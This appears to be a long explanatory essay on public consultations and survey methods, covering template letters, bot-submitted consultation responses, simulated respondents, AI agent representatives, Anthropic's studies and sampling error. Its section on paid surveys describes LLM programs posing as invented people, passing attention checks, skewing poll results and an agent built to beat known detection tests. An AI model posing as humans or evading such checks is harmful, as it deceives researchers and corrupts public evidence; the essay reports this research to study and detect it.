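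There is a reasonable case for counting every copy of a template letter. Each sender took the trouble to respond, and a template lets an illustrator without a lawyer answer questions such as whether the law on temporary copies needs clarifying. If officials dismissed these letters, they would mostly hear from organisations that can afford policy staff. A minister can also get some idea of how many people might protest from the number of senders.

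A count of letters measures how well a campaign is organised at least as much as how many people agree with it. A union with a million members on its mailing list can produce more letters than a charity with 500, even if its members care less. Repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger either. One template warned that an opt-out system would disproportionately harm small creators, because they are the least likely to opt out. This is a serious point, but officials could have assessed it just as well from a single copy.

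Reading only one copy of a template response would be a mistake, though, because many respondents to the copyright consultation added to the template they used. Suppose the council in our town gets 400 responses about AI parking appeals, and 300 use the same letter from a motorists' club. If officials read the letter once and set the other 299 aside, they will miss the carer who signed it and added two sentences about borrowed cars and a disabled badge.

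The best approach is to group the copies. Officials can consider the shared text once, read every addition separately, and publish the number of senders next to the name of the organisation that wrote the letter. The council could then report that 300 people sent the letter written by the motorists' club and 100 wrote their own, instead of announcing that 75% of responses opposed the plan. Software can find the shared passages, though this gets harder when senders use AI to reword them.

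### Australia, Colombia and the United States

Other governments have attracted far fewer responses on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in three countries that publish the comments they receive. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a roadmap for adopting AI ethically. The United States asked about AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

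| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Second largest group | Companies, 24% | Private sector, 25% | Companies, 9% |

(The Australian percentages cover the 447 responses that the government published.)

The British consultation received about one response for every 6,000 people, compared with roughly one for every 50,000 in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and a million in the United States.

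Colombia's responses came mainly from specialists. Almost 80% of respondents listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise, and only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organisations. In the United States, 81 of the 241 individuals stayed anonymous, and they strongly favoured open AI systems. Some gave a profession, such as artist or systems engineer. Australia also held meetings and online events, but released no details of who attended. These events filled 549 places, more than the number of written responses.

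Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for doing too little to publicise their consultations and help people prepare a response. They also conclude that policymakers did not respond to what the public told them and created no "feedback loop". Their eight recommendations include regular online town halls, wider advertising, support for AI literacy and efforts to reach under-represented groups.

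They are right that these responses did not come from a cross-section of the public, but that is because people chose whether to respond, not because the numbers were small. A random sample of 1,000 Americans can represent the country despite being a tiny fraction of it. Britain received 35 times as many responses as the United States and still heard mostly from one side of the argument. More advertising would bring in more people, but those with the most at stake would probably still be the most likely to reply. The recommendation to seek out under-represented groups is more promising because it would add missing views.

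Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a government has listened, because the final policy looks the same whether officials carefully considered an objection and rejected it or never read it. Officials can at least show their reasoning by listing the main objections and explaining what they did about each one. The British report does some of this by setting out the objections to each option, naming many of the organisations that raised them and explaining why the government is not going ahead.

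### Canada's consultation on AI transparency

Canada consulted the public on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September 2026. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), the government asked about five areas:

- identifying AI-generated content
- letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- providing clear and consistent information about AI systems
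- tracking serious incidents
- tracking what AI agents do (agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own)

Canada let people fill in an anonymous survey or send an email, and its discussion paper gave them background on each area, which is some of the preparation that Aaronson and Moreno recommend. Several of the questions are also easier for non-specialists than the British ones. Most people who have phoned a customer service line can say whether they would want to know that the voice was a machine's, though far fewer know how a government should track AI agents.

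Unlike Britain, Canada said it might use AI tools to process the responses if it received a lot of them. Such tools could group thousands of similar comments quickly, but a summary of common themes may leave out a comment that only one person made. Officials could guard against this by having people read the responses the software can't group, along with a random sample of the rest.

The Canadian government promised to publish a "What We Heard" report after reviewing the responses. To be useful, the report should state how many responses came from individuals, companies and campaigns, as far as an anonymous survey allows, and identify any proposal that officials changed because of a response. It should describe any percentages as shares of the responses, because writing "68% of Canadians" would be the same mistake as writing "3% of the public".

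## Answers that did not come from members of the public

The number of responses to a consultation can include some that no person sent. Computer programs apparently sent most of the responses to Britain's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. Between 12 October and 6 December, the government asked for views on several proposals, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. Officials judged 90,835 (76%) to be fraudulent and analysed the other 27,921.

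The fake responses received press coverage in October 2026, when Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of them in *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the study's main figures. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the fakes, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

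Officials identified the fakes partly by their path through the online form, which differed from that of a person filling it in by hand. Many were also duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The department has not disclosed its exact method and refused to release the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification.

Officials were probably still right to exclude the flagged responses. All but two of them answered just three questions, none included a written comment, and over 99.9% of those that answered three questions opposed the restrictions. Real groups are rarely so uniform. Even among respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. The majority in favour would disappear only if about 16,000 of the flagged responses, more than one in six, came from real opponents.

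The Guardian and Bowthorpe's news report *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) attributed the responses to AI bots. But Maani and Gilmore mention only bots and automated responses, as does the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times without a language model. Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, and they point out that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before, but they say their evidence cannot show who was behind this one.

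The responses left after the fakes were removed were still not representative of the population, so the 79.6% is only a share of responses. People aged 35 to 54 were 48% of the individuals who replied but 26% of the population, and people aged 75 or over were 2% of those individuals but 9% of the population.

### When fakes come with reasons

The fake responses in 2023 distorted the count but added no arguments, so officials who read the responses for arguments lost none by discarding the fakes. A language model could write a different story in the comment boxes of each fake response, which could mislead officials about the problems a plan would cause.

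In the town with the AI parking appeals, the carer's interview was evidence of a real objection only because the carer was a real person. A council that received the same story through an online form could look up whether a disabled badge belongs to a person or a car, but it would be harder to find out whether any resident drives a neighbour to hospital in borrowed cars. An official could phone the sender of any objection that would change the plan.

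Maani and Gilmore recommend better screening. They mention tests that distinguish people from software, and limits on the number of responses from one internet address. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A limit per address, for example, might shut out residents of a care home who share one connection.

### Language models in paid surveys

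Many online surveys pay people to answer, which gives them a reason to automate the work. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether researchers would notice automated answers by building a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys. Before each run, the program drew an imaginary person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party at random, in proportions based on census estimates. It also kept a record of its answers to keep later ones consistent with them.

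The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its answers also fitted the imaginary people it was answering as. An 88-year-old had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because the children had grown up. Imaginary respondents without a high-school diploma identified 30% of state capitals, compared with 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees.

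Westwood aimed to produce individual answers that a reasonable researcher would accept, not to reproduce American public opinion. But the study also found that someone could instruct the program to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

A few fake answers could change who leads in a close poll. If 49% of 1,000 people support a bill and 47% oppose it, supporters lead by 20 people, so adding 21 fake opponents would reverse the result. Although a lead that small is well within the margin of error, averaging several polls tends to cancel out chance errors but not fakes that all favour one side. Large majorities are much harder to overturn. If 64% of 1,000 people think AI is developing too fast, it would take more than 280 fakes to bring that share below half.

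### How common are they?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 ways of detecting AI agents. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, because failing a test is weak evidence of AI if many humans fail it too. The five tests that worked well measured typing patterns, asked for things that a language model can do but few people can, hid instructions that only software would read, or used Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms.

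| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

If 2.4% of real people and all AI agents fail, then agents made up about 4% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. Both figures are rough because the samples were small, and Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

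The suspected agents changed the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people interviewed in person. Excluding the responses that failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Agents that escaped detection would not appear in these figures. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a big problem. Six agents built by experts who had not seen the tests all failed. Another expert, who knew the tests in full, built an agent that passed the four it targeted, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

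Such an agent would be useless for making money, but a lobby group doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 21 fakes in the example above would cost about $130. The group's main difficulty would be getting 21 accounts that the survey company believed were real. This is the central point of *Reply to Westwood*, by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026). They argue that Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey when given the link, not that it can join a panel and take part repeatedly without the company noticing. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can check the results.

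One of the letter's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the letter. The letter's distinction is still sound, and the low failure rates on some platforms are consistent with it. But MTurk's failure rate was 41%, so not every company keeps suspicious respondents out.

Some fake respondents are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes people who buy and sell survey accounts and answer from other countries, often with little English. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, with authors from Prolific, that found little sign of chatbots so far. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who was not involved, called the study rigorous but said that coordinated fraud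 by humans was part of a broader challenge.

Real respondents also use chatbots to write their comments. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific respondents admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, although some may have had innocent reasons. Someone who uses a chatbot for comments has usually still chosen their own yes-or-no answers, so the percentages may be sound. But the reasons they give may be the chatbot's, which is a problem for researchers who want to learn what objections people have.

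Westwood urges researchers to rely less on online samples that almost anyone can join. Panels recruited from randomly chosen addresses, like the one used for the AP-NORC poll, are harder to infiltrate because nobody can sign up large numbers of fake people. A real member could still have an AI agent answer a survey.

### Asking a model instead of people

Some researchers openly generate artificial answers as a cheap and fast way to estimate what people think. They give a language model a profile, such as a 62-year-old retired bus driver in Ohio who votes Republican, and tell it to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this with many profiles, chosen to match the population's mix of ages, incomes and other traits, and count the answers.

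*Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study in which language models reproduced people's answers about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. That is impressive for questions on which people have settled views, but less so for questions like those Converse studied, where many people changed sides from one interview to the next.

Results are worse when the model is given only a person's demographic details. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier project, OpinionQA, that compared models' answers with polls of 60 American demographic groups. The models' answers differed substantially from the groups' answers, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped only modestly. The paper recommends adding attitudes and moral views to the profiles. This should make the answers more accurate, but researchers would need to survey real people to find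 out how many hold each attitude.

Simulated answers also tend to vary too little. Suppose 60% of older drivers in our town oppose the AI parking appeals. If a model gives the most likely answer for each of 100 imaginary older drivers, all 100 will be opposed, and an objection held by 1% of residents would never appear. The review *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* concludes that simulated answers may help researchers spot badly designed questions but cannot replace human samples for measuring how common something is or how groups differ.

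Errors about small groups are easy to miss. If a simulation is wrong by 30 percentage points about a group that makes up 2% of the population, the national figure changes by only 0.6 points, too little for a researcher to notice when checking it against a national poll. Adding more simulated people gives a more precise measure of the model's answers but doesn't bring them any closer to the public's.

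### Agents that speak for real people

A less drastic approach is to interview real people and have AI agents argue for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question and then joins a written discussion with other people's agents. After each round, another AI system drafts a policy and the agents respond to it.

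The researchers first tested the system with imaginary people, whose life stories a language model had written based on American demographics. They did not intend these as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. In all 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed at the earliest possible point. Real people would surely have disagreed more. To force some disagreement, the researchers instead had the representatives divide a budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

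The study measured each imaginary person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one that person wanted. If someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100. Across 5,947 discussions, imaginary people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. They also had more influence if their agents spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models.

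These findings suggest that a system like this could favour people who know how to instruct an agent. Limiting message length and randomising the speaking order would remove two of the advantages. Stopping people from telling their agents to be stubborn is harder. In a later experiment, 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

That experiment involved 746 Americans recruited through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

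Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each method. Agents closed less of the satisfaction gap on the study's other two measures: about 58% when participants compared the methods directly, and only 40% when they gave ratings during the process.

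The experiment measured how people felt about the process. It did not compare agents' arguments with the ones their owners would have made, so none of these figures shows how accurately an agent can predict what a person would say. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote that the agent was "steamrolled" and another reported having "no agency in the discussion". The study also had no human-only discussion, and when participants were asked to imagine one, they split evenly between preferring it and preferring to send an agent. People who already used AI and liked it were more satisfied with all three methods, so a sample of the whole public might be less enthusiastic than one recruited online.

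The case for such agents is strongest where people could not otherwise take part. Few people have time to join dozens of policy discussions, and many would need training to follow a technical one. An agent could also discuss confidential information that a company or government won't show to the public. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. But a person who sends an agent misses the chance to hear other people's arguments and reconsider. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after taking part themselves and 13.9 after sending an agent, a small but statistically significant difference.

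People whose interviews are used to build simulated agents have agreed to be represented, and they can complain if their agent gets them wrong. When a model is instead told to answer as an invented retired bus driver from Ohio, no one has given that consent, and no real bus driver will see the model's answers to correct them. If public input is meant to give people affected by a rule a chance to influence it, a simulation cannot do that, even if every answer is correct.

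A council could sensibly ask a language model to list possible objections to its parking plan before consulting residents. The list might include a problem for disabled people who travel in borrowed cars. The council would then have to find out whether anyone in the town had that problem.

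## Two large Anthropic studies: 80,508 users and 51,993 panel members

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a version of Claude interview 80,508 people about what they want from AI. Around the same time, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. Samples this large are rare in opinion research, but the people in the first had chosen to answer an invitation on Claude's website, and those in the second had signed up to a panel.

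### The interviews

Anthropic's invitation was slightly narrower in practice than *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) describes. The paper says that the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but only people with free or paid personal accounts at least two weeks old could see the pop-up, which asked for 10 to 15 minutes of their time (Anthropic, 2025). The interviewer did not run on Anthropic's business products, so an employee who used Claude only through a company account could not take part.

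The participants lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages. About 23,000 were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe. Together, these regions account for almost half of the interviews but only about a tenth of the world's people.

One participant posted a full transcript online under the title *what the ai*. Claude first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything. The participant wanted a partner for the technical side of 3D modelling. Claude asked what larger hope lay behind this, and when AI had felt like a step towards it. After these questions, Claude asked about ways of developing AI that would go against the participant's vision or values. The participant objected to AI that replaces artists. When Claude asked at the end whether anything was missing, the participant said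 for the first time that chatbots should flatter people less.

Claude also sorted the answers into categories. It assigned each person one main hope but as many concerns as they raised. The most common hope, at 19%, was for AI to take over routine tasks and leave more time for skilled work. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% had no concerns. Claude rated each person's overall attitude to AI, as expressed in the interview, from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more, which Anthropic counted as positive.

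These percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. The figure for unreliability is 26.7% when Claude codes only the answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it codes the whole interview for the problem. One of Anthropic's charts labels the attitudes of the remaining 33% "negative", although this group must include people who scored 4, the middle of the scale.

Anthropic cautions that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) adds that many figures rest on what people happened to mention, so researchers should confirm them with surveys that ask about those topics directly. People who dislike talking to machines are also unlikely to let one interview them. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on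 The Conversation* asks what else might be lost when a machine does the interviewing. A text interview, for example, cannot pick up tone of voice.

Despite its caveats, Anthropic wrote that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively." It should have written "67% of the people we interviewed". The Next Web generalized further in its headline, *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, although most humans do not use Claude.

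The interviews are much better evidence of the range of views among users. Only 6.7% of participants raised the risk of AI escaping human control or causing extinction, but that is about 5,400 people. A concern that one in 5,000 participants raised would still appear about 16 times. Like street interviews, these turn up details that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a Ukrainian office worker who cannot speak used Claude to build a text-to-speech program for chatting with friends at almost normal speed. But interviewing more users would not show why some people refuse to use AI at all.

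For a new monthly survey about work, Anthropic (2026) switched from inviting everyone to inviting a small random sample of users. It can now compare the people who answer with those who ignore the invitation, for example by how often they use Claude, but the results will still describe only Claude users.

### The survey

Anthropic commissioned a survey series, the Anthropic Public Record, to reach people who do not use AI. YouGov carried out the first round between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It drew 52 separate samples from its opt-in panel, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most samples and 500 in the smallest, with quotas for age, gender, education and race. It then weighted the answers to match the population aged 16 and over. People without internet access could not take part, so the weighting in effect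 uses the answers of similar people with internet access in place of theirs.

Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss was the most common worry (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Anthropic counted anyone above the lowest point on the scale as worried, so the 64% includes people who were only somewhat worried.

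The survey also found that 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. The question combined development with regulation, so a person who wants the government to fund AI research and one who wants it to restrict AI companies could both say yes. Support was weaker when Anthropic asked about eight specific areas of policy. Only in privacy and child safety did a majority want more than a minimal role for government.

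Anthropic gives a margin of error of ±0.6 points. This is wider than the 0.4 points the usual formula gives for 51,993 people because YouGov deliberately over-sampled small states and then gave their residents' answers less weight. A simple random sample of about 27,000 people would have the same margin as the one Anthropic states.

The state figures are much less precise, with margins of error from 2.6 to 9.1 points. Worry about job loss ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. If the true figure were 64% everywhere and each state had a margin of four points, the highest and lowest of 52 results would typically differ by about nine points by chance alone. Much of the 14-point gap could therefore be due to chance.

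### Why one study found 22% and the other 64%

In the interviews, 22.3% of people raised jobs and the economy as a concern, while 64% of people in the survey were worried about job loss. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, so it doesn't show that Claude users are a third as worried as other people.

Geography explains very little of the difference, because the figure for the North American interviews alone was 24.6%. Familiarity with AI explains more. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, only ten points below the national figure. They are the survey's closest match to the Claude users, though they are not the same people. Differences in wording and coding could easily produce the remaining gap of about 30 points. Survey respondents only had to mark "job loss" on a list, while interviewees had to think of it without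 help after ten minutes describing what AI could do for them, and Claude then had to recognise it in their answers.

Both numbers are correct, but 22.3% is the share of these users who brought the subject up, while 64% is the share of Americans who report at least some worry when asked. The attitude scores are even harder to compare with the survey, because Claude inferred them from whole conversations and the participants never rated themselves.

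### A sample of daily users

If Anthropic had asked only frequent users, it would have found less worry about job loss. In the survey, 70% of people who did not use AI at all were worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day.

A perfect random sample of 80,508 daily work users would put the share who are worried at 54%, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. As an estimate of the national figure, which is 64%, that would be ten points too low. Interviewing a million more daily users would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

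Weighting would not correct this sample, because it contains no non-users whose answers could be given more weight. It might even make the estimate worse. In the national survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high-school education or less. If the same is true among daily users, who probably include a larger share of graduates than the country as a whole, then weighting the sample to match national education levels would push the estimate below 54% and further from the truth.

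On other questions, frequent users resemble everyone else. Of the about 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, three points above the national figure. A sample of heavy users would thus have given a nearly correct estimate of national opinion on government involvement and a badly wrong one on jobs, and nobody could have told from the users' answers alone which estimate was wrong.

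### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how a sample's size and its selection combine to produce an error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives this identity:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. f is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between opinion and answering, coded as 1 for people who answered and 0 for those who did not.

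Meng's identity is closely related to Kohler's formula for self-selection, but it uses whether each person actually took part instead of their chance of taking part. If participation is recorded as 1 for the fraction f of people who took part and 0 for the rest, it has an average of f and a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)). Kohler's formula divides the standard deviation by the average, which here gives √((1−f)/f). Meng's version is exact and includes chance errors because it describes what happened in one particular sample.

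There are about 270 million people aged 16 or over in the United States, so the 51,993 respondents were about one in 5,200, and √((1−f)/f) is 72. For an evenly divided public, σ is 0.5. If ρ is just 0.001, then

error = 0.001 × 72 × 0.5 = 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, six times the stated margin. A correlation of 0.001 sounds negligible, but here it would mean that 206 of every million people who hold the view answered, compared with 179 of every million who do not. People who held the view would be only about 15% more likely to take part.

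A random sample also has some correlation by luck, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population, or 0.00006 here. A correlation of 0.001 is 16 times that. The typical chance error of a random sample of n people is 0.5/√n, which equals the 3.6 points when n is about 190. So even with a correlation this small, 51,993 answers would be no more accurate than about 190 from people chosen at random.

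As with the council's website poll, a bigger sample would not necessarily reduce the error. If YouGov doubled the sample by making everyone twice as likely to answer, the correlation would grow by about 40%, and the error would still be 3.6 points.

Meng applied the identity to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between answering a survey and voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that with this correlation, 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than answers from about 400 randomly chosen voters who all replied truthfully.

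### Ten million ballots and 250,000 Facebook users

A large sample famously failed to predict the winner of the 1936 US presidential election. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, had correctly predicted the previous five winners by posting mock ballots to voters. According to History Matters, a history website, the magazine polled ten million people that year and got more than two million cards back. Of these, 1,293,669 were for the Republican, Alfred Landon, and 972,897 were for President Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win in a landslide.

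Roosevelt received 43% of the returned cards that named either candidate, but about 62% of the votes cast for the two. About 5% of those voters had returned a card, so Meng's identity gives a correlation of roughly −0.09 between returning a card and voting for Roosevelt. A random sample of six people would typically have an error as large as the poll's.

Fewer than a quarter of the ballots came back, and Landon's supporters may have been keener to reply. Lusinchi, in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, challenges the usual textbook explanation, which blames the magazine's mailing lists because they came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so left out many poorer voters. The magazine had also asked people how they voted in 1932. Weighting the ballots to match the 1932 result would have put Roosevelt ahead, though it would not have removed all of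 the bias.

The same thing can happen to well-designed modern surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three surveys against official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Whom it invited | Usual number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
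| Delphi-Facebook | Random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of addresses with a known email or mobile number | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

The Facebook survey's margins of error were too small to see on a graph. But in April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The Axios-Ipsos poll had much wider margins of error, and they included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

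Both large surveys invited people at random and still missed the official figure, so a random draw is not enough if the list is incomplete or few people reply. The Census Bureau's list covered about 81% of its addresses, and roughly one in 13 of those invited answered. Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other online surveys, all small or medium-sized, and two of them missed the official figure.

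Weighting explains part of the difference. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau weighted by education and race and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. That estimate was two points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time. How Ipsos recruited its panel apparently mattered more than the weights.

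*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors that do not come from sampling and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first point is a fair warning about how to read ρ, because Bradley and colleagues calculated it from the total error. It therefore also includes the effects of how the vaccine question was worded, which differed between surveys. A survey can measure trends accurately if its error stays constant, as the British exit poll shows. But the errors of the two large vaccine surveys grew from month to month, so the surveys exaggerated the speed of vaccination as well as its level.

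The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that, in India, a survey with about 25,000 respondents estimated first-dose vaccination less accurately than one with about 2,700.

### Can weights repair an opt-in sample?

Weighting is meant to reduce the correlation between people's opinions and whether they answered. In the weighted version of Meng's identity, ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and their weight, which is zero for everyone who did not answer. But unequal weights also reduce the effective number of answers. In the Anthropic survey, they reduce it from 51,993 to about 27,000, which raises the middle term of the identity from 72 to about 100. The weights therefore improve the estimate only if they reduce the correlation by more than a quarter.

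They can cut it by far more than that. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled about 346,000 users of Microsoft's Xbox games console. Of these, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. The raw answers wrongly pointed to an easy win for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided the sample into thousands of groups by characteristics such as state, age, sex, education, party and vote in 2008. They used a statistical model to estimate Barack Obama's support in each group, drawing on data from similar groups where respondents were few. They then weighted each group by its share of the electorate. The corrected estimates were about as good as the leading averages of conventional polls.

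This approach, called model-based inference, worked for two reasons. First, the sample was 93% male but still contained some 24,000 women, whose answers could be given more weight. Second, a person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, so self-selection could distort the results only slightly within each group.

YouGov uses similar models and has a respectable record with them. In the 2017 British election, it correctly forecast that the Conservatives would lose their majority, when most pollsters expected them to keep it. In 2024, its final forecast of 431 seats for Labour and 102 for the Conservatives was 19 too high for Labour and 19 too low for the Conservatives. When the Pew Research Center compared nine opt-in samples with official figures in 2016, YouGov's did best.

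Raw panel data still need a lot of correction. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined 60,000 YouGov panel members who took part in an academic survey around the 2024 presidential election. YouGov had selected them to resemble American adults, but Chooi left out the final weights because the survey team had based them partly on the election result. Among respondents whom records confirmed as voters, the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Trump averaged −0.003. A correlation of that size in the Anthropic survey would mean an error of about 11 points before weighting.

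Chooi then corrected the 2024 answers using the correlations from 2016, which reduced the typical error in a state's Trump vote from 13 points to 5. A pollster could have done this before election day. But the correction worked only because Trump's supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree both times and the 2016 result was available to measure that underrepresentation.

No election has shown how many Americans are worried about AI and jobs, so YouGov cannot correct its panel in this way. Weighting by party helped the Xbox study a lot, but it helps little here because Anthropic found that AI did not divide Americans strongly by party, region or education on most questions. Weighting by characteristics that barely affect an opinion won't change the estimate much, even if the estimate is wrong.

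Pew's later tests give a rough idea of the size of the errors that remain after weighting. In the comparison by Mercer and Lau, the weighted opt-in samples missed the known figures by an average of 5.8 points. The errors were largest for young and Hispanic adults, partly because of false answers. YouGov may be more accurate than the average opt-in panel, and errors on facts such as health insurance may differ from errors on opinions. Still, even with an error of six points in either direction, most Americans would be worried about job loss (58% to 70%) and in favour of government involvement (65% to 77%).

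Anthropic calls its ±0.6 points a "margin of sampling error", the standard phrase for a random sample, but AAPOR does not accept the usual margin of error for opt-in samples. Like a credibility interval, the figure depends on assumptions, mainly that panel members think like other people of the same state, age, gender, education and race. The ±0.6 describes how much the result would vary by chance if that were true.

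The most obvious threat to this assumption is that people who join online panels may use AI more than others of the same age and education. Anthropic could check this by asking members of an address-based panel how often they use AI, and could then weight YouGov's sample to match. If that sample had ten points too many daily work users and ten points too few non-users, the 16-point difference between those groups in worry about job loss would make the national figure 1.6 points too low. That error is nearly three times the stated margin, but still small.

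## Recruited panels asked to write or judge an AI's values

AI companies have also asked recruited panels how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input on technology, had about 1,000 Americans write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this model was the first language model trained on principles from a public process.

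Anthropic could do this because it already trained its models with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles (a constitution), mostly in the form "Choose the response that is more X". During training, a model compares pairs of answers against these principles and learns to give the kind that fits them better, so a different list produces a different model.

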